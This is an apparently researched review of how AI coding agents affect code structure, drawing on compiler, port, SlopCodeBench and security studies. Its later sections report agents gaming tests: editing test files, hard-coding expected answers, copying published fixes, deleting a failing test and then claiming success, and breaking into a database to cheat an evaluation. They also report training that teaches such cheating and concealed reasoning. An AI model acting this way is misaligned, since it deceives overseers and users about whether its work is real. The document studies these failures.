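The first instruction copies a value from a register, a fast storage slot in the processor, into memory. The second copies it straight back and is usually unnecessary. An IR identifies each value, but an optimiser that works on assembly text has to infer which value is which and check that no other part of the program jumps to a point between the two instructions. Each processor has its own assembly language, so this work is hard to reuse across processors. The compiler has an IR, and harshanu.space reports 15 optimisation passes over it, so Lattner is presumably describing a later clean-up stage.

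The second group is about the parser, the part that builds the tree. Lattner says it gets some unusual cases wrong and recovers poorly from errors. After finding an error, a good parser skips to a sensible place, such as the next semicolon, and continues, so the programmer gets several useful messages at once. A test suite of valid programs never runs this error-recovery code.

Lattner's third example is the most serious. A C program usually begins by including system headers, files that declare standard functions such as the one for printing text. These headers are harder to process than ordinary code. Lattner writes that the compiler appears to hard-code the items its tests need instead of reading the headers. He takes this apparent special-casing as a sign that the compiler won't generalise well beyond its test suite.

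A famous bug report suggests that the compiler does read at least some system headers, though it may still contain hard-coded items. Soon after the release, a user found that it could not build "hello world", usually the first program that anyone writes in a new language. The error message cites line 34 of the system's own header for input and output, so the compiler was reading that file. It failed because it could not find two further headers, which a C compiler is supposed to supply itself.

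Random testing gives a better idea of whether the compiler generalises. Regehr (2026) tested it with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs. In someone else's earlier trial, the compiler had silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr reduced each failure he found to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix it. After 11 fixes, he found no further errors in tests with about 200,000 new programs from each tool.

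Regehr points out that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its original tests that its architecture could not handle C in general. Eleven repairs would not have been enough to fix such a compiler, so his result is good evidence that the core design is sound, at least for the part of C that his tools cover.

Codex's descriptions of the bugs also show where the code was weak. Four of the eleven fixes were to code that narrows 64-bit operations to 32 bits. Two more were to places where the compiler called a function that returns how a value is stored, when it needed the value's C type. Regehr did not judge the quality of the fixes, and says he does not want to understand the compiler's code.

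### Programs it should have rejected

Zhao and colleagues ran the finished compiler on SpecBench's C compiler task. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests (failing 1 of 46) and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones (failing 50 of 299), a validation gap of 14.5 points. The agents that wrote the compiler had never seen SpecBench's visible tests, so "visible" is a little misleading here.

Most of the 50 failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted. It compiled a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, and another that stores the text "hello" in a numerical variable. GCC rejects both. Jones independently found that the compiler accepted invalid code, including arithmetic on whole structs, which C doesn't allow.

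The compiler did much better on valid programs that combine features, passing over 97 per cent of them. If that rate holds for all 238 valid programs in the held-out suite, at most 7 of them failed, and the compiler accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid programs. Without the invalid programs, the gap would almost disappear. So there is little sign of feature isolation, the problem that broke the SQL database.

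However, 150 of the valid held-out programs came from the GCC torture suite, a collection of over 900 difficult C programs. Carlini's agents had worked on that suite, so these tests were not really held out for this compiler. The 88 programs written to combine features are better evidence, and the compiler could have failed at most two of them.

A suite of valid programs gives an agent no reason to write the missing checks. Every C compiler needs a rule that rejects variables declared twice in the same scope, for example, but adding one can't raise the score. Valid programs compile with or without a correct rule, so the score changes only if the rule is slightly too strict and rejects a valid program, which lowers it. The rest of Carlini's tests had the same limitation, because the Linux kernel and the open-source projects are valid programs too.

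Jones instead blames the model's training data, arguing that a model learns from code that compiles, which doesn't contain the errors a compiler must detect. But if Lattner is right that the training data included GCC and LLVM, it also included the code that detects those errors. The suite is therefore the better explanation for why the agents left the checks out, though both may have contributed. Jones notes that free tests exist for the 80 relevant clauses of the C standard. Adding them would also test the architecture, since a well-organised compiler should have an obvious place for the new checks.

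Zhao and colleagues say that Claude built the compiler under continuous human supervision and entirely against the torture suite. Carlini, whose account they cite, says that the agents ran without active human intervention and that he used several suites, real programs and comparisons with GCC. His account of the process is more reliable because he ran the project. He did guide the agents by watching their mistakes and writing tests, but nobody reviewed every change. The case therefore only weakly supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that even careful human-guided development leaves such a gap.

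They also give the compiler's length as 186,000 lines, whereas Carlini gives 100,000. Jones writes 106,000, but he also reports 351 files averaging 531 lines, which comes to about 186,000. The published code was therefore probably closer to 186,000 lines when Jones examined it. Carlini had said that Claude would keep adding to the compiler after the announcement, which may explain some of the difference. Carlini may also have counted lines differently.

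### New features that broke old ones

Near the end of the project, Claude often broke working code when it added a feature. Carlini responded with stricter automatic testing of every commit, so that agents could no longer add changes that broke existing code. The tests blocked these changes but did not make the code easier to change. When he later tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing functionality.

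The code that starts Linux on some processors must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60, and Claude never managed to shrink it enough. The compiler uses GCC for this part instead, which Carlini calls cheating.

One would expect frequent breakage from a tangled architecture, and it is probably the most worrying structural evidence in the project, but it has other possible causes. The parts of a compiler depend closely on one another even in a good design. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), on a later C compiler built by agents, notes that early choices about how to represent a program constrain the stages that follow. Carlini's agents also began every session with an empty context, and 16 of them were editing at once. He believed the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do. Nobody has counted the breakages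 over time or traced them to particular parts of the design, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributed.

### Does a known design protect the structure?

Knowledge of how GCC and LLVM work was not enough to prevent a gap in the C compilers that agents built for SpecBench. Some of those agents used the same model as Carlini, yet the median gap was 55 points under AIDE. SpecBench's roughly 2,000 runs cost about $39,000 in total, or about $20 each, which is about a thousandth of Carlini's budget. Its agents also had 46 visible tests, while Carlini's had over 900 in the torture suite alone. Carlini's larger budget, his additional tests or his agents that looked after the design may have mattered more than the model's knowledge of compilers.

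A port, which rewrites an existing program in another language, gives agents a much more specific design to follow. In May 2026, Anthropic's Bun team ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days for about $165,000. They used Bun's existing suite of about 60,000 tests, which could test either version because it was written in a third language.

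Sumner wanted the new code to look as if a machine had translated the old code line by line. The agents followed a written guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and two reviewing agents checked each piece of work. The reviewers could therefore object to a change in structure even if every test passed.

When the agents had to make all the code compile, they began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

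The port also improved one aspect of the architecture. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 separate Rust packages. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between packages, a structural rule that the tests could not enforce. Agents first decided where the interdependent code should go and then moved it, which produced about 16,000 compiler errors for them to fix.

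The port passed the whole suite but introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. In one case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048, which sharply reduced the number of long file names that Bun could handle. The new version is nevertheless widely used. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

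Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the suite was good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why anyone should trust it to catch mistakes in a million new lines when it had missed so many bugs in the old ones. He also describes Bun's Zig code as hacks on top of hacks. If he is right, a faithful translation would preserve those hacks. However, he has an obvious interest in defending his language, and he does not review the Rust code.

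Some patterns from Bun's old Zig code did carry over into the Rust version. Rust normally checks that a program uses memory safely, but code in blocks marked "unsafe" can skip some of these checks. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. Many of the blocks came from translating Zig directly. Now that the port works, Sumner plans to remove them gradually.

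Copying a design therefore preserves its structure to the extent that someone checks the copy against the original, and it also preserves the original's faults. A port can pass the original's tests without copying its design. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a port of an AI agent from Rust to Python that mirrored the original's test suite but shrank the code from 648,789 lines to 52,685. The port's developers later had to split one monolithic part into smaller modules.

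Studies of ports could easily measure such changes by using the original program as a baseline, but not all of them do. *Req2Rust* (2026), a study of translation from C++ to Rust, evaluates translations by whether they compile, how many tests they pass and how much unsafe code they contain. A port could do well on all three measures even if it split a well-organised program into hundreds of unrelated functions.

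## Is it the tests or the repeated editing that damages the structure?

The agents that built Claude's C Compiler spent two weeks both working towards test suites and patching code that earlier agents had written. Either could explain why new features kept breaking old ones. An agent that has to make a test pass may take a shortcut that the test doesn't detect. But an agent that keeps extending a program may crowd more and more logic into the existing code, even without tests to pass.

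The evidence so far shows that the structure of code gets worse as agents repeatedly extend it, even when they can't see a test suite. This suggests that the editing itself causes some of the damage, which better tests would do little to prevent. However, much of the poor structure is already present in the first version, and a test suite may cause further damage.

### Extending a program without seeing the tests

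*SlopCodeBench* measures what repeated editing does to code when the agent can't see the tests. Gabriel Orlanski and co-workers wrote 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a specification. At each later checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with the existing files and a specification of what to add, but no record of the earlier conversation.

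In one problem, the agent has to write a program that searches source code. At first the program only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches that match the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have a lot to rewrite when the other languages arrive. The specifications cover only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the architecture.

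The agents never see the test suite or its results, but they see worked examples in the specifications, some with the exact output required, and can write their own tests. They therefore can't optimise directly against the fixed suite, but they might still optimise against the examples or their own tests.

### How to measure erosion and verbosity

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each condition adds one. In the shop program, the discount function with a branch for each combination has a complexity of 6 because it contains four "if" statements and one "and". The version that adds the discounts together has a complexity of 4.

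Orlanski and colleagues combine complexity (CC) with the number of lines of source code (SLOC) to give each function *f* a "complexity mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a small search program has three functions:

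| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find matches | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| Read the rules | 8 | 25 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Print a match | 2 | 25 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Only the matching function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 150/200, or 0.75. Suppose a new feature needs 21 lines and five conditions. If the agent adds them to the matching function, that function's mass rises to 20 × √121 = 220 and erosion rises to 0.81. If the agent puts them in a separate function, erosion falls to about 0.66.

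The erosion measure has a weakness. If a programmer split the matching function into two halves with a complexity of 8 each, erosion would drop to zero even though every branch remained.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ duplicated lines| / all lines

A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 200-line program has 40 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

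These measures cover only part of what a program's owner would call architecture. Verbosity might pick up the copied-rates version of the shop program if the copies look alike, but erosion would not. Neither measure checks for library code that nothing uses, which was the main fault Ma and colleagues found.

### What happened to the code

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. Between the start and end of a problem, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Verbosity rose mainly because duplication grew by 96 per cent, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

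Claude Opus 4.7's work on a command-line tool called forge shows how this happens. The tool's main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python module to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the module with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, one for each way of typing the option. It never moved the shared logic into a helper function. This is the same pattern as in the branching discount function, but here the agent had no visible test suite to prompt it.

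Code can therefore decay without a visible test suite. But repeated editing was not necessarily the cause, because the programs also grew, and a program that does more needs more branches. An agent given all the specifications at once might have written an equally eroded program in a single session, and SlopCodeBench has no control that tests this.

A rough calculation also suggests that most of the erosion was there from the start. Erosion averaged 0.68 across all checkpoints and rose by about 0.026 per checkpoint. With an average of 5.4 checkpoints per problem, that implies about 0.62 for first versions and 0.74 for final ones. The agents were already writing long, heavily branched functions in the first session. Some of that may come from editing within the session, which these figures can't separate from the model's initial draft.

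### Are human projects a fair comparison?

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories to see whether this happens to software in general. They sampled up to 30 commits from each one's history, 13,667 in all.

| Measure | Agent programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
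| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Agent code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as human code. Erosion rose in 103 of the 196 human repositories (53 per cent), barely more than the half expected if it drifted up or down at random. Human projects became more verbose almost as often as agent programs did, although more slowly. Agent code therefore decayed more often mostly because its erosion rose more often.

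The rates of change are hard to compare because the human projects are much older and often much larger. The new feature in the search program added 70 to a total mass of 200 and raised erosion by 0.06. In a repository with a total mass of 20,000 and an erosion of 0.34, the same careless edit would raise erosion by 0.002. A large project can therefore accumulate many bad edits before its erosion rises noticeably. The steps also differ, since an agent's checkpoint adds one set of features, whereas months of work may separate two sampled commits.

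The gap in average levels is more convincing, but the programs also differed in kind. Many of the agents' programs are command-line tools, and the code that interprets options and chooses an action tends to have many branches. The human sample includes web frameworks and scientific libraries, and it excludes abandoned projects. Popularity makes little difference, since average erosion was 0.33 for projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 for those with 10,000 or more.

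Some of the recent human commits probably contain AI-written code. In the 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, erosion rose by a median of 0.014 between the two periods. That is too small to affect the comparison much.

The human histories suggest that years of editing need not damage a program's structure, at least when people do the editing and can stop to reorganise the code. Many of those people also run test suites all the time. A fairer comparison would have programmers work through the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time.

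Code from newer models is still more eroded than the human average. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, average erosion at the highest effort setting listed is 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.50 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1. At medium effort, both Astra and Opus 5.5 score 0.70. Verbosity has improved more, and Astra's best figure, 0.16, is below the human average. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether these models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

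### Adding pressure from tests

An experiment on the same benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of tests. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four recent models on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. After each turn that changed the code, one group of agents received general advice to simplify their functions and test them properly. Another group received the same advice plus a coverage report, which listed the changed functions containing lines that the agent's own tests didn't run. Neither group could see the benchmark's tests.

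The coverage report raised final erosion for three of the four models, by 0.067 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.056 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.108 for GPT-6 Luna. The rise for Claude Haiku 5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. The models edited their own code repeatedly with or without the report, so repeated editing alone cannot explain the difference.

Still, this is only limited evidence that tests damage structure. The advice alone lowered erosion by 0.13 to 0.38 relative to a third group, which received no messages. The agents with the coverage report therefore still wrote somewhat less eroded code than that third group. The report may have distracted them from the advice to simplify. An agent can also meet a coverage target by writing more tests, whereas a failing test in a fixed suite requires a change to the program.

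The effect was also much smaller on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries in one conversation. The coverage report raised erosion there by 0.012 on average.

A fourth group received a list of overly complex functions instead of the coverage report. Its average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so repeated editing doesn't have to raise erosion. But much of that improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, between 8 and 18 per cent of the difference remained for three of the models.

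### One test at a time

In the Thoughtworks trial of test-driven development (TDD), every agent had to reach at least 80 per cent test coverage, so all of them wrote tests. The agents differed in the order in which they worked, and the solutions written without TDD usually ranked higher.

One batch in *TDD inside the agent loop* included a third workflow, in which agents wrote their tests before the code but did not alternate between one test and one small change. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each design blind:

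| Workflow | Turns taken by the two agents | Design scores |
|---|---|---|
| No required order | 21 and 31 | 8 and 8 |
| Tests first, then code | 27 and 17 | 8 and 6 |
| One test at a time (TDD) | 96 and 90 | 7 and 6 |

The agents that wrote their tests first took about as many turns as those with no required order and, according to Opus, they too planned the whole design in advance. The TDD agents took about four times as many turns and developed the design one test at a time. This fits the view that working in small steps fixes a design too early, with or without tests.

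However, two solutions per workflow are too few to settle the matter, and one of the test-first designs scored as low as the worst TDD design. The trial's five batches also contain only 18 different programs, because the same two non-TDD programs appear in all three medium-sized batches. The judge, Opus, was not entirely consistent either. It reversed the order of those two programs between the first of these batches and the next two, although its scoring method had changed in between.

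### Security over ten rounds of edits

Other qualities besides structure can decline while tests continue to pass. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise 24 small programs for tasks such as logins, passwords and database queries. Each series of revisions lasted ten rounds, with requests for new features, more speed, better security or unspecified improvements.

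With GPT-4o, 43.7 per cent of 96 series ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with, according to Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns. Even when GPT-4o was asked to improve security, 28.6 per cent of series did. GPT-4o is an old model, and these counts include minor problems. When Chen and colleagues counted only serious vulnerabilities in code from three other models, between 4.2 and 10.5 per cent of series got worse.

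If the amount of editing were the main cause, the series with the most changes should have deteriorated most often. In the GPT-4o data, the number of changed lines was only weakly related to whether security declined, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.16. However, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), an earlier study of ten-round revisions, reports that later rounds added vulnerabilities faster than early ones, and that more complex code tended to have more of them. Complexity could therefore be one way repeated editing weakens security, but a correlation can't confirm that.

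Chen and colleagues also compared ten rounds of editing with and without tests. They let GPT-5-Nano change one set of programs freely and, in another set, kept a revision only if it passed the program's tests. Claude Opus 4.5 then looked for weaknesses that Semgrep doesn't detect, such as missing safety checks. In one of their examples, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked users' input. A test suite would not catch this if it never sent bad input.

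These hidden weaknesses increased in 12.5 per cent of series without the test requirement and in 22.9 per cent with it, even though the series with the requirement involved 43 per cent fewer changed lines. On its face, this is the most direct evidence that selecting for passing tests does harm.

The result is uncertain, though. The percentages correspond to 12 and 22 series out of 96, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large slightly less than one time in ten. When Chen and colleagues required revisions to pass both the tests and a Semgrep scan, the rate went back to 12.5 per cent, even though the scan alone had raised it to 20.8 per cent. Two requirements that each raise the rate would be unlikely to leave it unchanged when combined, so some of the variation is probably noise. Moreover, the rate measures security as judged by a language model, not how the program is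 organised.

### Inherited mistakes

Unnoticed mistakes can also make a program harder to extend. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of 20 requests taken from the histories of real projects. Each agent built on its own earlier work and never learned the results of the hidden tests. Once the code contained an undetected mistake, the next request failed about twice as often.

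Cuadron and Gupta then compared agents building on their own code with agents building on human code, using only code that had passed the hidden tests. On average, the agents did just 1 percentage point worse on their own code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 100 shorter series of changes, where the extra difficulty came from test failures agents had left unrepaired rather than from code that was harder to maintain.

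A falling pass rate over a long series of edits is therefore weak evidence that the architecture has decayed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) does find cases where a change works on human code but fails on agent code that passed the same tests. It attributes many of these differences to subtle behaviour that measures of complexity and verbosity don't fully capture. Researchers have to measure structure directly to find out how tests and editing affect it.

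### The comparison that is missing

Tests and repeated editing may also cause different kinds of damage. In the SlopCodeBench runs, logic accumulated in a few functions. In the Fluent UI experiment, the agents with tests often put working code outside the library and left the library unused, whereas those without tests delivered real, if incomplete, libraries. Erosion measures how much logic is concentrated in a few functions, but not whether the library is used.

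Separating the two causes would take four groups of agents working on the same programs. Two groups would receive the complete specification at once, one with a visible test suite and one without. The other two would receive the same requirements in stages, again with and without the suite. The staged group without tests would show the effect of staged editing, and the single-stage group with tests would show the effect of the suite. The group with both would show whether tests do more damage when an agent has to keep extending its own code. All four would need the same budget, because agents with tests tend to work longer.

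SlopCodeBench already supplies the staged group without tests. Researchers could create a staged group with tests by showing agents part of its hidden suite and keeping the rest for the final evaluation. None of the studies below makes that comparison:

| Study | Could agents see the tests? | Did they edit repeatedly? | Did researchers measure structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | In 12 of 18 runs | Yes, but far more with tests | Yes, by auditing the library |
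| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly, by reading and sorting programs |
| *SlopCodeBench* | No, only examples | Yes, over 3 to 8 checkpoints | Yes, erosion and verbosity |
| Chapados and colleagues | Only their own, with or without a coverage report | Yes, in every group | Yes, mainly erosion |
| *TDD inside the agent loop* | Only their own, written in different orders | Far more with TDD | Yes, as judged by a language model |
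| Chen and colleagues | Tests decided which revisions to keep in some groups | Yes, for ten rounds | No, security |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Not in the main experiment | Yes, over 20 requests | No, correctness |
| **Missing comparison** | **A fixed suite for half the agents** | **In stages for half of each group** | **Yes, after every stage** |

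## How often do agents cheat on tests outright, and does training teach it?

The agent that let forge's main function grow to 240 lines did not cheat, because each edit was a real attempt to add what the specification asked for. But agents do sometimes cheat, by editing the tests, storing the expected answers or copying a published solution. How often they cheat depends heavily on the model and on whether it can solve the task honestly. There is good evidence that training on test results can teach a model to cheat, but very little on whether it also teaches poor architecture.

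### Cheating and structural drift

Outright cheating means getting a test to pass without attempting the behaviour it checks. Structural drift happens when honest edits gradually make a program harder to change. The discount function with a branch for each combination is an example of drift, because no branch hard-codes the result for a particular order.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a project over many stages, describes a similar case in a compiler. An agent fixed a problem by deleting an interface the specification required. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere in the code happened to catch the resulting error, but the deletion blocked later development of that part of the compiler.

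Some cases are harder to classify. The agents that built to the test in the Fluent UI experiment didn't tamper with anything, yet several didn't use the requested library. Researchers have found cheating much easier to count than drift, because a cheat usually leaves specific evidence, such as a changed test file or a stored answer, while drift leaves only a program that is worse than it could have been.

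### Tests that no honest program can pass

In 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced *ImpossibleBench*, which makes cheating easy to identify by giving agents coding tasks they cannot pass honestly. They used a language model to alter the tests of existing tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, which means an agent can pass only by violating the specification. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime.

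The benchmark has two kinds of altered test. A "one-off" test changes a single expected answer. A "conflicting" test keeps the original answer and adds a different one for the same input, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. They had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each.

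The tasks based on SWE-bench involve repairing real projects with many files. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks in this group and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On short programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing.

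Prompt wording made a large difference on the contest problems. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 per cent with the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the agent to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating might have been a reasonable response to contradictory instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't demand that they pass the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

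An honest agent had to give up on every task in the benchmark, whereas most real tasks have an honest solution, so these rates don't mean that GPT-5 cheats on half of its ordinary work. They measure how often an agent cheats when it can't pass the tests honestly. An agent is in the same position when a real task is beyond its ability.

### Three ways to catch a cheat

EvilGenie, the 2025 benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, measures cheating on problems, most of which can be solved. It uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and puts the tests in a folder where the agent can read and change them. Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning the tests reject some answers the problem statement allows. In one, any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions is a correct answer, but for one input the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent has almost no chance of passing unless it copies that answer.

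Gabor and colleagues looked for cheating in three ways. They ran held-out tests, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked language models to judge the code. They then reviewed the flagged programs by hand. Converted from percentages to numbers of programs, the results were:

| What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
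| Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the test files before testing, clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrote a heuristic, clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Outright cheating was therefore rare on the clear problems and common on the ambiguous ones, although nine problems are too few to rank the agents. Cheating also didn't always work, as two of Claude's three hard-coded programs for clear problems failed some of the visible tests.

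The total depends on whether the definition includes the 30 heuristic programs from Claude. One searched every possibility for small inputs and returned zero for all larger ones, on the assumption that most of the large test cases had that answer. Gabor and colleagues count such programs as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because they may be the best the agent can do.

The language-model judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added little. The held-out tests flagged legitimate programs that were too slow or failed on an unusual input, and they did not flag the Gemini program that came from a run with altered test files. Checking for changed files can also raise false alarms. Gemini deleted the test files after five of its runs on clear problems, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to a tendency to clean up files.

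### Rates at the end of 2026

The lowest rates are now much lower, but rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from a benchmark that tests agents for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

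Gray Swan argues that the rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at 0.8 per cent of opportunities would have about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

The benchmarks behind GPT-5's 76 per cent cheating rate in 2025 and Astra's 0.8 per cent in 2026 create different incentives to cheat, so the two figures don't show a trend. Cursor's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 also suggests that newer models don't always cheat less.

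Harder tasks can also bring cheating back. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. Harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but a successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard versions, but cheated at rates of 1.8 and 1.2 per cent on the harder ones. Those increases are small enough to be chance, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions.

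Agents face temptations to misbehave in benchmarks, so benchmarks can't show how often they misbehave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the review of their work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

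Severe overstatement occurred in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions in the sample but only 0.1 per cent of Transluce's own. The headline figure of about 2 per cent therefore covers only the public sessions, and the combined rate is about 1 per cent. "Severe" means blatant or having significant consequences, which helps explain why the figure is so far below the 37 per cent of reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim. None of these figures is a cheating rate, because an agent can overstate its success without cheating on a test.

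Even if agents rarely cheat, individual incidents can be very serious. Zhang points to an internal OpenAI agent that broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

### How training on tests can reinforce a shortcut

Reinforcement learning on test results gives the same reward to a program that special-cases the tests and a program that solves the general problem, if both pass. Training then reinforces the behaviour that produced each program.

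Training on passing programs can compound this effect. On the invented hard task, selection raised special-casing from 5 per cent of attempts to 61 per cent of passing programs. A test loop doesn't change the model, so the next task starts again from 5 per cent. But suppose developers train the model to imitate its passing attempts, so that it special-cases 61 per cent of the time. If the pass probabilities stay the same, selection multiplies the odds of special-casing by 30 again, and special-casing makes up 98 per cent of the next set of passing programs.

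On the easier task, where the general design passes with probability 0.8, the same process reduces special-casing from 5 per cent to 3.8 and then 2.9 per cent. Training on tests should therefore teach shortcuts mainly when the tasks are too hard for the model or the shortcuts are unusually easy. Real training changes a model more gradually, and it can also make the general design more likely to pass.

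Real training data contains shortcuts that pass the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from the data used to train one coding model. In 19.4 per cent of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case the task description covered. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but training on them still rewards the wrong behaviour.

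In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reports that a model learned to cheat when it was trained on repairs to real projects and rewarded for passing the tests. Without monitoring, the trained model used suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix, in 37.8 per cent of its attempts on three benchmarks. When the team penalised such behaviour during training, the rate was 1.3 per cent.

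| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without monitoring | Trained with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone looking only at the total would choose the model that cheated more. Late in the unmonitored run, honest success fell sharply even though the pass rate could stay high. However, the team used the same monitor to penalise and count shortcuts, so the 1.3 per cent excludes any the monitor missed.

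Training also doesn't reinforce every shortcut. In an earlier sample of attempts, the team flagged 30 per cent for fitting code to the visible tests, but those attempts passed less often than average. Attempts that retrieved a finished solution were much rarer and passed more often than average. Reward alone would therefore favour copying a solution over fitting code to the tests in that set-up, at least if the difference in pass rates came from the behaviours themselves and not from the tasks that prompted them.

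### What the before-and-after figures compare

AI developers had reported the problem before these studies. *Countdown-Code* summarises 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a model in training first learned obvious cheats, such as rewriting the scripts that graded it. Under stronger optimisation, it kept cheating but began to conceal its intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic also attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing partly to training that had rewarded the behaviour.

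In 2026, Thaman reported exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These are sibling models that DeepSeek built from the same base, not one model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples after its initial training, whereas R1-Zero went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore had more reinforcement learning, but it also lacked the examples, which might have discouraged cheating. Thaman calls the comparison observational and doesn't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning.

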